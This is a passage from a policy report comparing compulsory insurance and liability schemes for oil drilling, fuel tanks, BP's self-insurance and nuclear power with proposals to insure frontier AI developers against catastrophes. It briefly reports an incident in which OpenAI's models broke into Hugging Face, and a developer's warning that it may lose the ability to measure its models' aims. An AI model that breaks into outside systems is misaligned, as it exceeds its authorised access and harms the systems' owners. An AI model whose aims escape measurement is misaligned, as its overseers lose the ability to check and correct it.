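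Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They found a substantial change in entry, as their theory predicts. This evidence is indirect, because a new small company in a dangerous trade might be there to escape liability or because it is cheaper or more specialised. A later study of pollution, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, gives only partial support. It compared American states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times, and suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but did not necessarily become more numerous. It also found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis allowed for pollution and the choice of liability rule influencing each other. Shifting risk into small firms therefore seems to reduce the effect of liability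 but not eliminate it.

A mandate that covers everyone who does the hazardous work removes much of the small contractor's advantage, because it too has to pay for security and will add the cost to its price. Exempting small firms would make the problem worse.

### Insurance for fuel tanks

The Texas bond leaves the driller liable for the whole cost. Insurance shifts some of that cost off the firm, which creates more moral hazard, so the evidence from Texas cannot show that compulsory insurance would work as well. Underground tanks at American filling stations are a closer test of compulsory insurance. Steel tanks corrode and leak, many stations are small businesses, and a bad leak can cost more to clean up than the station will ever earn.

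Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that compulsory insurance suits small firms such as gas stations better than fines or safety rules do. A small firm can escape a fine through bankruptcy, and it can ignore a safety rule because regulators cannot inspect every station. Checking that a station has a valid policy is much easier.

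Federal rules from 1988 required tank owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Many states met the requirement for them through public funds, which were paid for mostly by a fuel tax and charged every owner the same fee, around $100 per tank. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

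Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's base premium was $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The insurer took 10 percent off for extra leak detection and added 10 to 20 percent for a past leak.

After the change, annual leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Michigan's extra drop of about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites was 23 percent of its starting rate. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 leaks avoided, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Michigan did not lose more stations than Illinois. About half of the extra drop came from stations that stayed open throughout, which closed more of their old tanks. The rest came from stations that eventually shut, which in Michigan were the more leak-prone ones.

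Michigan started with more leaks and nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old at its long-running stations, so it had more room to improve. A federal deadline in December 1998 for protecting old tanks against corrosion may also have helped Michigan most. However, the gap between Michigan and Illinois had already narrowed in 1996, which suggests that insurance played a part. Owners who feared higher premiums might have hidden leaks, though they risked a fine of $11,000 a day and losing their cover. Records were also poor, with installation dates missing for 14 percent of tanks in Michigan, 53 percent in Illinois and 64 percent in Indiana.

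Owners in all three states had some kind of cover, so the comparison shows that risk-priced insurance prevents more leaks than flat-fee cover. It does not show that insured stations leak less than uninsured ones would, which is the test Abraham and Schwarcz set for regulation by insurance.

### Small and rich AI developers

These studies suggest that if AI developers had to post security before training or releasing a model, the poorest developers would change most. Some would close, some would sell their work to richer rivals, and those that remained would take more care. Moving work to larger firms was an improvement in Texas because those firms had better records. But the larger AI developers also train the most capable models, so the same shift could give more of the work to developers whose accidents would do the most damage.

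The richest developers could treat the requirement as a minor expense. If a law asked Anthropic for $1 billion of financial security and accepted cash, as Texas does, the company would lose only what it could have earned on the money. At 5 percent a year that is $50 million, about half a day's revenue at the rate it reported for the first half of 2026. No surety or insurer would examine its models. The fuel tank rules are looser still. EPA (2014), the federal environmental agency, lists a financial test among the ways to comply, and Yin and colleagues note that large petroleum companies can use it to insure themselves. Rules like these let firms that are rich enough avoid outside inspection. A mandate that accepted only an independent insurer's policy would at least bring in an inspector.

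Texas could decide how much security to require more easily than an AI regulator could. Every well eventually needs plugging, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so lawmakers who set a bond too low can still look up what the right amount would have been. Nobody can look up the right amount for a frontier model. Requiring $20 billion in security would exclude almost every small developer and still cover only a fraction of the harm from the worst disasters. More firms could afford $100 million, but that would cover almost none of the harm.

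Tank insurers also had more losses to learn from. Owners and inspectors discover about 12,000 new leaks a year across the United States, and an underwriter can predict much of the risk from a tank's age and the number of its walls. An insurer of frontier models has few if any claims to study, so it does not yet know which features of a model indicate lower risk.

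## BP's decision to insure itself, and the Deepwater Horizon spill

The smallest Texas drillers took too little care partly because they could not pay for the damage they did. BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, could pay for almost any damage it caused, and in 1991 it decided to go without insurance wherever it could. In 2010 its Macondo well caused the largest oil spill ever in American waters, and BP paid nearly all of its share of the costs with its own money.

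### Why BP stopped buying insurance

Large companies usually insured against big losses and paid for small ones themselves. BP did the same until the early 1990s, when it began insuring against small losses and paying for big ones itself. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 1993) explains why. Clifford Smith had also co-written the 1982 article arguing that shareholders who own stakes in many companies gain little when one of them insures. Insurers could still offer BP a service, because they process small, frequent claims efficiently and are good at evaluating and monitoring the routine risks behind them.

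Doherty and Smith thought BP was better placed than insurers to bear losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It had more capital than they could commit, and it knew more about its industry's risks. Insurers would also base BP's premiums on its past losses, so they would recover any large payment over the following years. For example, if an insurer paid BP $500 million for a wrecked platform and then raised its premium by $100 million a year for five years, the payment would in effect be a loan.

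BP's own records also supported self-insurance. According to IndustryWeek's *Covering Nontraditional Risks* (2004), BP paid $1.25 billion in premiums over the ten years to 1991 and claimed only $250 million. But ten years is too short to judge the value of insurance against rare disasters. Knott's *Watching the World Energy Insurance Harder to Find* (1993) reports that the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, another company's platform, caused a loss of $1.4 billion. One fully insured loss of that size would have brought BP's claims to $1.65 billion, more than it had paid in premiums. Henry Labram, BP's head of insurance, made a better argument when he said that insurers were uncomfortable covering losses large enough to hurt BP.

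Doherty and Smith describe BP as still insuring mainly its smaller losses. Labram describes a stricter policy, under which BP bought insurance only when a law or contract required it. Chris Perrott, BP's insurance manager, told Coppack the same in *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance*. Perrott saw no "point of transferring risk to a company that is smaller than we are". He said BP could manage without insurers because it had a good loss record, a very strong balance sheet, and many risks that were unlikely to go wrong together.

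BP made an exception for its directors. Insurance Insider's *(Re)insurers face $400mn BP D&O claim* reports that it bought a $400 million policy of a type that protects directors personally when the company cannot pay on their behalf. A director who is sued cannot spread the risk across many investments, as shareholders can.

### Jupiter Insurance

BP placed much of its cover with Jupiter Insurance, its captive in Guernsey. Before the spill, Jupiter would pay up to $700 million for any one event. Business Insurance's *BP can tap captive for $700M in loss of rig* (2010) reports that Jupiter had about $6 billion in capital, took $1.05 billion in premiums in 2009, and bought no reinsurance. This meant there was no reinsurer to ask BP how it ran its plants. Other energy companies' captives, and those of drug companies, typically pass on losses beyond the first $100 million or $200 million to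 reinsurers, according to Insurance Times.

Rating agencies did examine Jupiter's finances. In January 2010, three months before the spill, A.M. Best warned that Jupiter's earnings could swing widely because it kept so much risk and had no reinsurance. The warning did not concern the safety of BP's wells, and A.M. Best still gave Jupiter a high rating. In 2005, Standard & Poor's had rated Jupiter at the same level as BP because Jupiter was BP's captive (Claims Journal, *S&P Affirms Jupiter’s ‘AA+’ Rating; BP Absorbs Hurricane Losses*, 2005).

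BP's captive insurer, Jupiter, lost $590 million on the spill, according to Insurance Insider's *BP doubles captive loss limit after $590mn Deepwater hit*, and its annual premiums then rose to about $2 billion. Such an increase would have been a heavy cost to BP if it had come from an outside insurer, but the money paid to Jupiter stayed within the group. BP also let Jupiter keep more risk, raising its limit to $1.5 billion per event (Insurance Journal, 2011).

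### Who paid for the spill

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. The well leaked about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico before engineers capped it in July. BP operated the well and owned 65 percent of it, and its partners Anadarko and MOEX owned the rest. Transocean, a contractor, owned the rig, and another contractor, Halliburton, had cemented the well.

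*Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster* (King 2010), a report for Congress, says that BP did not buy insurance. Milliman, an actuarial firm, mentions some cover through Lloyd's but gives no amount. Neither account suggests that outside insurers bore more than a small part of BP's loss.

The other companies had ordinary policies. King estimates that the insurers of BP's two partners faced up to about $1.4 billion in claims, though Milliman gives that figure for all the companies directly involved in the project. Transocean had insured the rig for $560 million, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Transocean also had $750 million of liability insurance. BP had refused to buy such cover for itself, but it tried to claim on Transocean's, arguing that it was an "additional insured", a party that another company's policy also protects. The Texas Supreme Court ruled against BP in February 2015.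 BP gave up the claim in a settlement that May, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015).

In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It estimated its total cost at $40.9 billion by the end of that year, and at about $65 billion by 2018. The table compares the 2018 estimate with the sums that laws and insurers had provided for.

| | $ billions | Share of BP's eventual cost |
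|---|---|---|
| Federal cap on damages | 0.075 | 0.1% |
| Most that a driller had to prove it could pay | 0.15 | 0.2% |
| Jupiter's loss | 0.59 | 0.9% |
| Transocean's liability insurance | 0.75 | 1.2% |
| All the liability cover offshore insurers could offer | 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.9% to 2.3% |
| BP's claims fund | 20 | 31% |

If BP had bought all the liability insurance available on the offshore market, it would still have paid about 98 percent of the spill's cost itself. Kenneth Abraham's *Catastrophic Oil Spills and the Problem of Insurance* (2011) suggests that BP's fund will probably make people less aware of how poorly the available insurance matches such losses.

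### What the law required

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the operator of an offshore well strictly liable for a spill but capped its liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million. The cap did not apply to clean-up costs, or to a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011), in *Deepwater Drilling*, note that victims could also sue under state law, and that Texas and Florida set no cap on damages. They conclude that the federal cap reduced what a driller could expect to pay but was rarely the actual limit on what it would pay. BP promised to pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found it grossly negligent.

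The act also required drillers to prove in advance that they could pay for a spill. They had to show $35 million for each 35,000 barrels that a well might release in the worst case, up to a maximum of $150 million. A company with several wells had to meet the requirement only for its most dangerous one. The Macondo well leaked about 53,000 barrels a day, so within two days it passed the 105,000 barrels at which the maximum applied. Without the maximum, a driller would have had to show $4.9 billion for a spill of this size, at the same rate of $1,000 a barrel.

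Most companies met the requirement with an insurance certificate, but a driller could self-insure by showing that it had enough money. As with fuel tanks, this let it comply without an insurer's inspection.

Raising the required amount would have protected victims better, since half of the 32 companies drilling in deep water in the Gulf in 2009 were worth less than $30 billion. Cohen and colleagues consider it fortunate that the spill happened to BP, because many smaller drillers would have gone bankrupt. But insurers could certify no more than about $200 million for this purpose. A requirement of several billion dollars, with self-insurance still allowed, would have left most of the drilling to companies rich enough to insure themselves.

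### Warnings BP already had

By insuring itself, BP may have lost an inspector who might have noticed that something was wrong before the spill. Offshore insurers had once accepted risks with little technical analysis, but King reports that by 2010 they required engineers to evaluate those risks. Simon Boxall, of the broker Marsh, told Coppack that insurance makes companies more disciplined about managing risk. Marsh makes money from selling insurance, but Doherty and Smith also thought insurers were good at monitoring, at least for BP's smaller risks.

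BP had plenty of inspections, however. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Cohen and colleagues write that outside auditors had found "serious deficiencies" in the refinery's control of major risks, and that an internal audit in 2004 had found similar problems across the company. Harshly critical outside audits from 2002 and 2004 never reached the executive in charge of BP's refining business. Half of each refinery employee's bonus depended on cutting costs and only a tenth on safety. BP measured safety by counting injuries to staff, which would not reveal a growing danger of explosion.

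An insurer's findings would have been harder to ignore than these auditors' findings, even though it might not have found anything they had missed. A local manager can file away a critical audit, but someone at head office has to ask why if an insurer refuses to renew a policy or doubles the premium. This could also have helped on the Deepwater Horizon, where workers interviewed before the accident said they would raise safety concerns with managers on the rig but feared reprisals if they took them any higher.

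Moral hazard would have been a minor drawback for a disaster of this size, since BP would still have paid almost all of the cost. It would have been more serious for accidents small enough for the policy to cover in full. The greater obstacle is that BP could have rejected an insurer's conditions and gone without the policy, as it had already chosen to do.

### A careless company with its own money at stake

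The spill can also be read differently, because BP was not judgment-proof. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, point out that the damages would have bankrupted almost any other company, but BP could pay them. Its shareholders had a strong reason to want the well drilled safely, and by June 2010 they had lost almost half the value of their shares. BP had also recently borne most of the liabilities from the Texas City explosion because it insured itself, according to Insurance Insider's *BP’s strategy will limit industry bill*. Its safety statistics improved after that explosion, then worsened again from 2009.

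A lack of assets therefore cannot explain the accident. Cohen and colleagues point to conflicts of interest inside the company, where a manager judged on this year's costs may have changed jobs by the time an accident happens. In *BP's Failure to Debias*, Shefrin and Cervellati (2010) blame psychological biases in BP's investment decisions. If either explanation is right, giving a company more to lose will not make it careful enough. That strengthens the case for an outside inspector, though the inspector need not be an insurer.

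A national commission appointed by President Obama also concluded that better management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout". It found the government's oversight inadequate and proposed reorganising the agencies responsible. In the later court case, the judge assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton (Fortune 2014).

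An insurer might have missed the same faults. The best evidence is that Transocean shared the blame, and its insurers did not prevent the accident despite having about $1.3 billion at stake on the rig and its liabilities. This evidence is limited, because those insurers had more reason to inspect Transocean's equipment than BP's plans for the well. Some of the mistakes also came too late for any underwriter to catch. On the day of the explosion, workers misread a pressure test from which they should have realized that the cement had not sealed the well. An underwriter visiting months earlier could at best have noticed poor training or weak supervision.

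The spill shows that a company able to pay for its accidents may still not be careful enough. It cannot show that self-insurance made the accident more likely, because nobody can observe how BP would have operated with an insurer. Coppack reports that other big energy companies also kept large risks, with deductibles of up to hundreds of millions of dollars, although none had gone quite as far as BP. A better test would compare the accident records of many such companies, adjusting for differences in what they drill and refine.

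### Developers that know their own models best

OpenAI, which has discussed creating a captive insurer, could use much of BP's reasoning. Anthropic's market value is about 75 times the $20 billion that Trout considers the maximum insurers could provide, so the richest developers, like BP, have more capital than the insurance market can offer them. They also know more about their models than an underwriter who relies on the test results they choose to share, because their staff trained the models and can test them at any time.

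BP had the same advantage over its insurers, but it did not help when bad news did not reach the people in charge. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may know that a safety test is unreliable while the executive who approves the release does not. The developer is in some respects worse placed than BP was, because the physics of an oil well is well understood, while Anthropic has warned that it may become less able to measure its own models' aims.

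Perrott's three reasons for going without insurance also fit a frontier developer less well. Its record of losses covers only a few years, and each new model makes that record less relevant. It may have a strong balance sheet, but its risks are linked because many customers use the same few models. BP's other oil fields kept earning money while it paid for the spill. A developer that found a dangerous fault in its main model might have to withdraw that model from every customer at once, and lose much of the income it needed to pay the victims.

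## Nuclear power, where the largest hazards are insured

BP could refuse insurance and go on drilling, but the owner of an American nuclear power station has much less choice. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner must have money available to compensate victims of an accident at its own plant. Later amendments also require it to help pay for accidents at other owners' plants. Insurers and other owners inspect its reactors.

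Electricity companies had been reluctant to build reactors because they could not get enough insurance. The Price-Anderson Act required them to buy as much as insurers would sell, had the government cover a further layer of losses, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Congress later made the owners of large reactors take over the government's layer.

### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site has $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies that share the premiums and the losses. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country divide the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are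 known as retrospective premiums, because owners pay them only after an accident. If a court finds that even this may fall short, each owner owes up to 5 percent more, or $7.9 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is

$0.5 billion + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

This total is also the cap on liability, so the owner owes victims nothing beyond it. Congress has to decide whether to give them more, and the act does not promise any particular sum.

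Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. ANI pays the first $0.5 billion, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors pays $2 billion even if all of them ran perfectly. A company whose only reactor caused the accident pays $100 million, or 1 percent of the damage, although it also loses the reactor.

| Damage | ANI pays | Reactor owners pay | Cost per reactor | Unpaid unless Congress acts |
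|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | 0 |
| $200 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $183.7 billion |

Insurers provide only about 3 percent of the $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the owners' layer as a self-insurance system for the industry. Unlike BP's self-insurance, it exposes each owner to as much liability for another owner's accident as for its own, which gives each a reason to care how the others run their plants.

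The owners' money is not held in a fund. The law also limits how much an owner pays each year (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC). In 2020 the limit was about $20.5 million per reactor, so collecting $100 million per reactor would take almost five years. If some owners failed to pay, ANI would advance up to $30 million for one accident.

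Victims of a severe accident have to prove only that radioactive material from the plant harmed them, not that anyone was careless. The owner's policy also covers suppliers and anyone else who contributed to the accident, and ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so all the claims go to one insurer.

The scheme has dealt with one serious accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later sent back what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available, so other reactor owners paid nothing.

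### What the insurers inspect

The act, as published by OpenJurist, lets an owner self-insure the first layer, as oil drillers and tank owners could. Yet Arceneaux and colleagues found that every commercial power plant bought its cover from ANI, probably because the price is low. A site with one reactor pays an average of $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2 percent. Trout took 2 to 3 percent as the average for American liability and property insurance. ANI also sets aside about three quarters of each premium for ten years, then returns whatever the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned 92 percent of what it had set aside in 2008. If refunds continued at that rate, a $1.1 million premium would cost about $340,000 after the refund.

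ANI is the only seller of this insurance, so an owner who dislikes its conditions cannot go to a less demanding rival. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview by the insurance broker WTW, the ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier says ANI does not "rubber-stamp new policies" and may be unable to cover a plant in an unsuitable place. Its engineers aim to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend itself against any that come. They look at how a plant monitors groundwater and radioactive releases, stores waste, prevents fires, protects its workers and prepares for emergencies.

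Accurate records of what a plant released help ANI defeat mistaken claims, so fear of lawsuits encourages record-keeping in nuclear power. In cyber insurance, the same fear led insurers to accept investigations that produced no written report.

Reactor size and the number of people and buildings nearby affect the premium most, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. These factors might influence where a company builds, but they give it no reason to run an existing plant more carefully. ANI also adjusts the premium for a plant's operating record. Its inspectors give each site an engineering rating, and Trout reports that a poor rating adds a surcharge.

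The surcharge is too small to matter much by itself. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 91 percent of the time produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $320 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Even a surcharge of 20 percent on the average premium would be only $220,000, which the reactor earns in five and a half hours of running, and a one-day shutdown would lose the owner more than four times as much.

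### The owners' mutual and the industry's inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the NRC decided that owners might be unable to pay to clean up their sites. It now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and the only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities. In 2019 NEIL also reinsured 27 percent of ANI's liability risk, so the owners were insuring one another even in the first layer of liability coverage.

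InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that NEIL has its own nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses. After a disaster, NEIL could demand ten times a member's annual premium, so it requires members to have a good credit rating or post collateral. It has never had to make such a demand.

Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's most important condition may be that its members join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is nominally voluntary, but a plant needs property insurance to keep its licence, and only NEIL sells enough of it.

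The utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island because they feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, Taylor and Wolak (2012) quote the head of Detroit Edison telling other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". INPO collects operating data from every plant and organises reviews by people who run other plants. If the reviewers find a serious gap, INPO records it as an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

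INPO keeps its findings private and cannot fine anyone. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend the meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. At BP, by contrast, critical audits never reached the executive in charge of refineries. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and to the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

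The insurer ANI also considers INPO's judgments, after the NRC's, when it decides whether a new operator is ready. Trout's 2025 article reports that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with INPO's safety index. A plant that does badly with INPO therefore tends to pay higher premiums, though the correlation could just mean that both organisations notice the same faults.

### Whether insurance made the plants safer

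American nuclear plants have improved a great deal. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010, and treat INPO as a major cause of the increase. Output mainly measures reliability, but the causes of unplanned shutdowns often matter for safety too. The NRC tracks precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong, and these mostly became rarer in the decade to 2020. No American plant has had a major accident since 1979.

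It is hard to say how much of this is due to insurers. Every plant has the same compulsory insurance, so there are no uninsured plants to compare. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules, INPO began its reviews, and owners had just seen how much money an accident could cost them. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that premiums are related to measures of safety. This suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones, but it does not establish that the premiums made any plant safer.

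The timing is evidence against crediting insurers with improvements in reactor safety. ANI wrote its first policy for a reactor operator in 1958, so insurers had covered American reactors for two decades when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979. The large changes after the accident were the NRC's new rules and INPO. Insurance probably helped mainly by making INPO hard to avoid and by making every owner share in the others' losses.

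Insurers, who had money at stake, seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. Trout's 2025 article cites a 1981 study that found that premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer. Part of the gap may have come from the extra that insurers charge for uncertainty. The insurers' figure would also be much too high today, since 95 reactors at that rate would have a serious accident about every four years.

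### The subsidy and other criticisms

Critics of nuclear power consider the liability cap a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it and the owner pays nothing for that protection. The anti-nuclear Clamshell Alliance's *Inadequate Accident Insurance* calls it "clearly a subsidy", although it mistakes the first layer of insurance for the whole cap. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026) objects on free-market grounds, arguing that markets should determine both insurance and safety without government incentives.

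The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody knows. In the $200 billion accident above, $183.7 billion goes unpaid. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year, its owner would avoid an expected cost of about $1.8 million a year, which is more than the average premium. If the chance were 1 in a million, the owner would avoid only about $180,000 a year.

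Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap does little harm if it is well above what the company could have paid alone. Trout argues that the scheme leaves victims better off than unlimited liability for a single utility would, because the operators of 94 other reactors would also contribute. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the $13.4 billion then available in the United States exceeded the total for the next ten countries combined. China's scheme provided $48 million. But Trout also suggests that raising liability would keep increasing safety spending up to somewhere around $200 billion, more than ten times the American cap.

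A related weakness is that ANI has no financial stake in losses above $500 million. If a stronger containment building would turn a $100 billion accident into a $1 billion one, ANI would pay $500 million either way. The other owners would save about $15 billion in retrospective premiums, which gives them a reason to want the building. Only the regulator and the public have a reason to reduce losses above $16.3 billion.

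Flat charges further weaken the link between risk and price. In 2019 the charge for administering the second layer was $30,000 for every reactor, whatever its record, and refunds depend on the whole industry's claims. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that underwriters still rely mainly on judgment because they have seen so few claims in six decades. For the same reason, insurance has to influence conduct mainly through inspections and conditions of membership.

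### Trout's case for copying the scheme

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar arrangement for what it calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap and regardless of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Trout thinks this would avoid many of the problems that defeated cyber insurers. Developers could not drop an insurer that gave unwelcome advice, because the cover would be compulsory. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not undercut one another. The pool would also keep the benefits of any safety research it paid for. With no claims to learn from, insurers would have to study how accidents could happen.

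*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI. It points out that a nuclear operator can be liable for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and proposes the same rule for AI developers whose systems others misuse.

Kierans and colleagues mention Kapoor's objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, have centralised control, clear physical limits and separate catastrophic events. They answer that they are comparing AI with nuclear power stations, not weapons. But power stations have the same features, which make them easier to insure, so the objection still applies. Kierans and colleagues also accept, citing Baum, that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

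Trout's argument depends on insurers being able to tell which AI companies are riskier, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt. Trout concedes in a 2025 article that this challenge is "undeniable" but argues that a government agency would face it too, because nearly all the expertise is inside the industry. An insurer that cannot price a developer's risk could still refuse cover until the developer adopted particular safeguards, but it would need to know which safeguards work.

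### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

A company needs a licence from the NRC to run a power reactor, and it must carry insurance to keep that licence. No American law requires a licence or insurance to train a frontier model. A licensing law could change this, but it would be harder to enforce than reactor licensing, because a developer can train a model in another country, whereas a reactor stays where it was built. Nor can anybody recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work.

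Nuclear plants are also similar to one another and change slowly. Nearly all American power reactors use ordinary water for cooling, and most have run for decades, so a reviewer from one plant knows what to look for at the next. Breitmaier says ANI follows a new operator's preparations for years, whereas a frontier developer may replace its main model within months, and the new model may have faults that the old one didn't.

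There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to raise the $15.8 billion that reactor owners would pay, each would owe about $3.2 billion. The developer that caused the accident would bear a fifth of that layer, so it would have more reason to be careful than a single-reactor company, which bears 1 percent. The richest developers could pay, but a rival's mistake might bankrupt a smaller one. All of them might also be short of money at once if the accident hurt the whole industry.

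Shared reputation may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear owners police one another because the public could do without nuclear power, and because regulated revenues leave them little to gain from taking risks. Banks, their other example, could gain a lot from taking risks and knew that the economy depended on them. Frontier AI developers can also gain a lot from taking risks, and they are coming to hold a similar place in the economy. A developer can even win customers from a rival that has an accident. Anthropic sold shares at a high price four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though that incident was too small to show how investors would react to a disaster.

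Even the nuclear industry is having trouble extending its system to new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are balking at joining INPO. Some new projects also fall outside the usual insurance rules, because the Department of Energy rather than the NRC will authorise them, and ANI does not cover reactors under that department's authority.

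Reactor accidents have physical limits that help underwriters. A plant contains a known amount of fuel in a known place, and ANI can count the people who live nearby. Harm from an AI model is not confined to one area, since copies of the model may run in thousands of companies at once. It may also be difficult to prove which developer's model caused the harm, whereas investigators can usually trace a large release of radiation to its source. A policy limit would still cap the insurer's loss, so the insurer would need to estimate how often losses reach the limit, but not how bad the worst accident could be. That estimate requires some idea of how the losses begin.

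ANI has a small staff and gets much of that information from others. It starts its review of an operator from the findings of the NRC, which had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion when Taylor and Wolak wrote. Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation, but hopes that insurers could study AI risks and help prepare for later rules. In nuclear power, however, a federal agency was already licensing reactors before ANI insured its first operator.

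## Proposals for compulsory insurance and a mutual owned by frontier developers

A company cannot run an American power reactor without insurance, and it must help pay the victims if another company's reactor has a serious accident. Frontier developers face neither rule, and three proposals would change that. Trout (2025), in the article on regulation by insurance, calls for a law requiring a few developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want developers to set up a mutual and insure one another. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would have developers jointly pay any damages a bankrupt rival could not.

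Trout works for AIUC, Kvist and Dattani co-founded it, and Kvist used to be a product lead at Anthropic. AIUC would probably gain business if developers had to buy insurance, because a new insurer would need someone to write standards and test models. Friedman, who was a law student at the time, does not appear to have a similar interest.

### Trout's mandate

Trout favours compulsory insurance because neither developers nor insurers are likely to act without a law. Developers are racing one another, so none wants to be the first to spend heavily on cover, and insurers dislike risks with no history of claims. Trout expects that any insurers who did cover AI catastrophes would charge more than 10 percent of the policy limit each year or add exclusions that removed much of the protection. At 10 percent, ten years of premiums would pay for a total loss. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to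 0.5 percent of the limit each year.

Trout compares two versions of the law.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for biological or nuclear harm, failure of critical infrastructure, or systemic failures of AI agents |
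| Acceptable insurers | Any, including pure captives | Only highly rated insurers, and no pure captives |

Insurers would probably be willing to sell the policies that a broad mandate required, but they would compete on price and learn about the risk mainly by waiting for claims. With so many small customers, they could not afford to inspect each one closely. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If the law required them to cover catastrophes, these would still be one risk among many under a policy that paid at most $100 million. One insider told Trout that insurers might then form a working group on catastrophes, or might assign the subject to someone who was already busy.

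Trout concludes that a broad mandate would do little if any good. That seems too harsh for small companies. The bonds Texas required from oil drillers were also small, and they still drove out many of the worst operators. But $100 million is a third of 1 percent of a $30 billion loss, and Google could provide it through a captive insurer without any outsider examining its models.

The narrow mandate would require more cover than insurers now want to sell. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few specialists would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Probably nobody would offer much more than $500 million. Trout wants to use this shortage to create a new, specialised insurer. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they did not, in which ordinary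 insurers together cover a risk that none of them wants to take alone. The association would charge more than a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members.

Either kind of insurer would almost certainly be a monopoly, as the nuclear insurers are, so developers could not avoid its conditions by switching insurers. It would have only a handful of customers, with billions of dollars at stake on each, so it would have to learn about the risks without waiting for claims.

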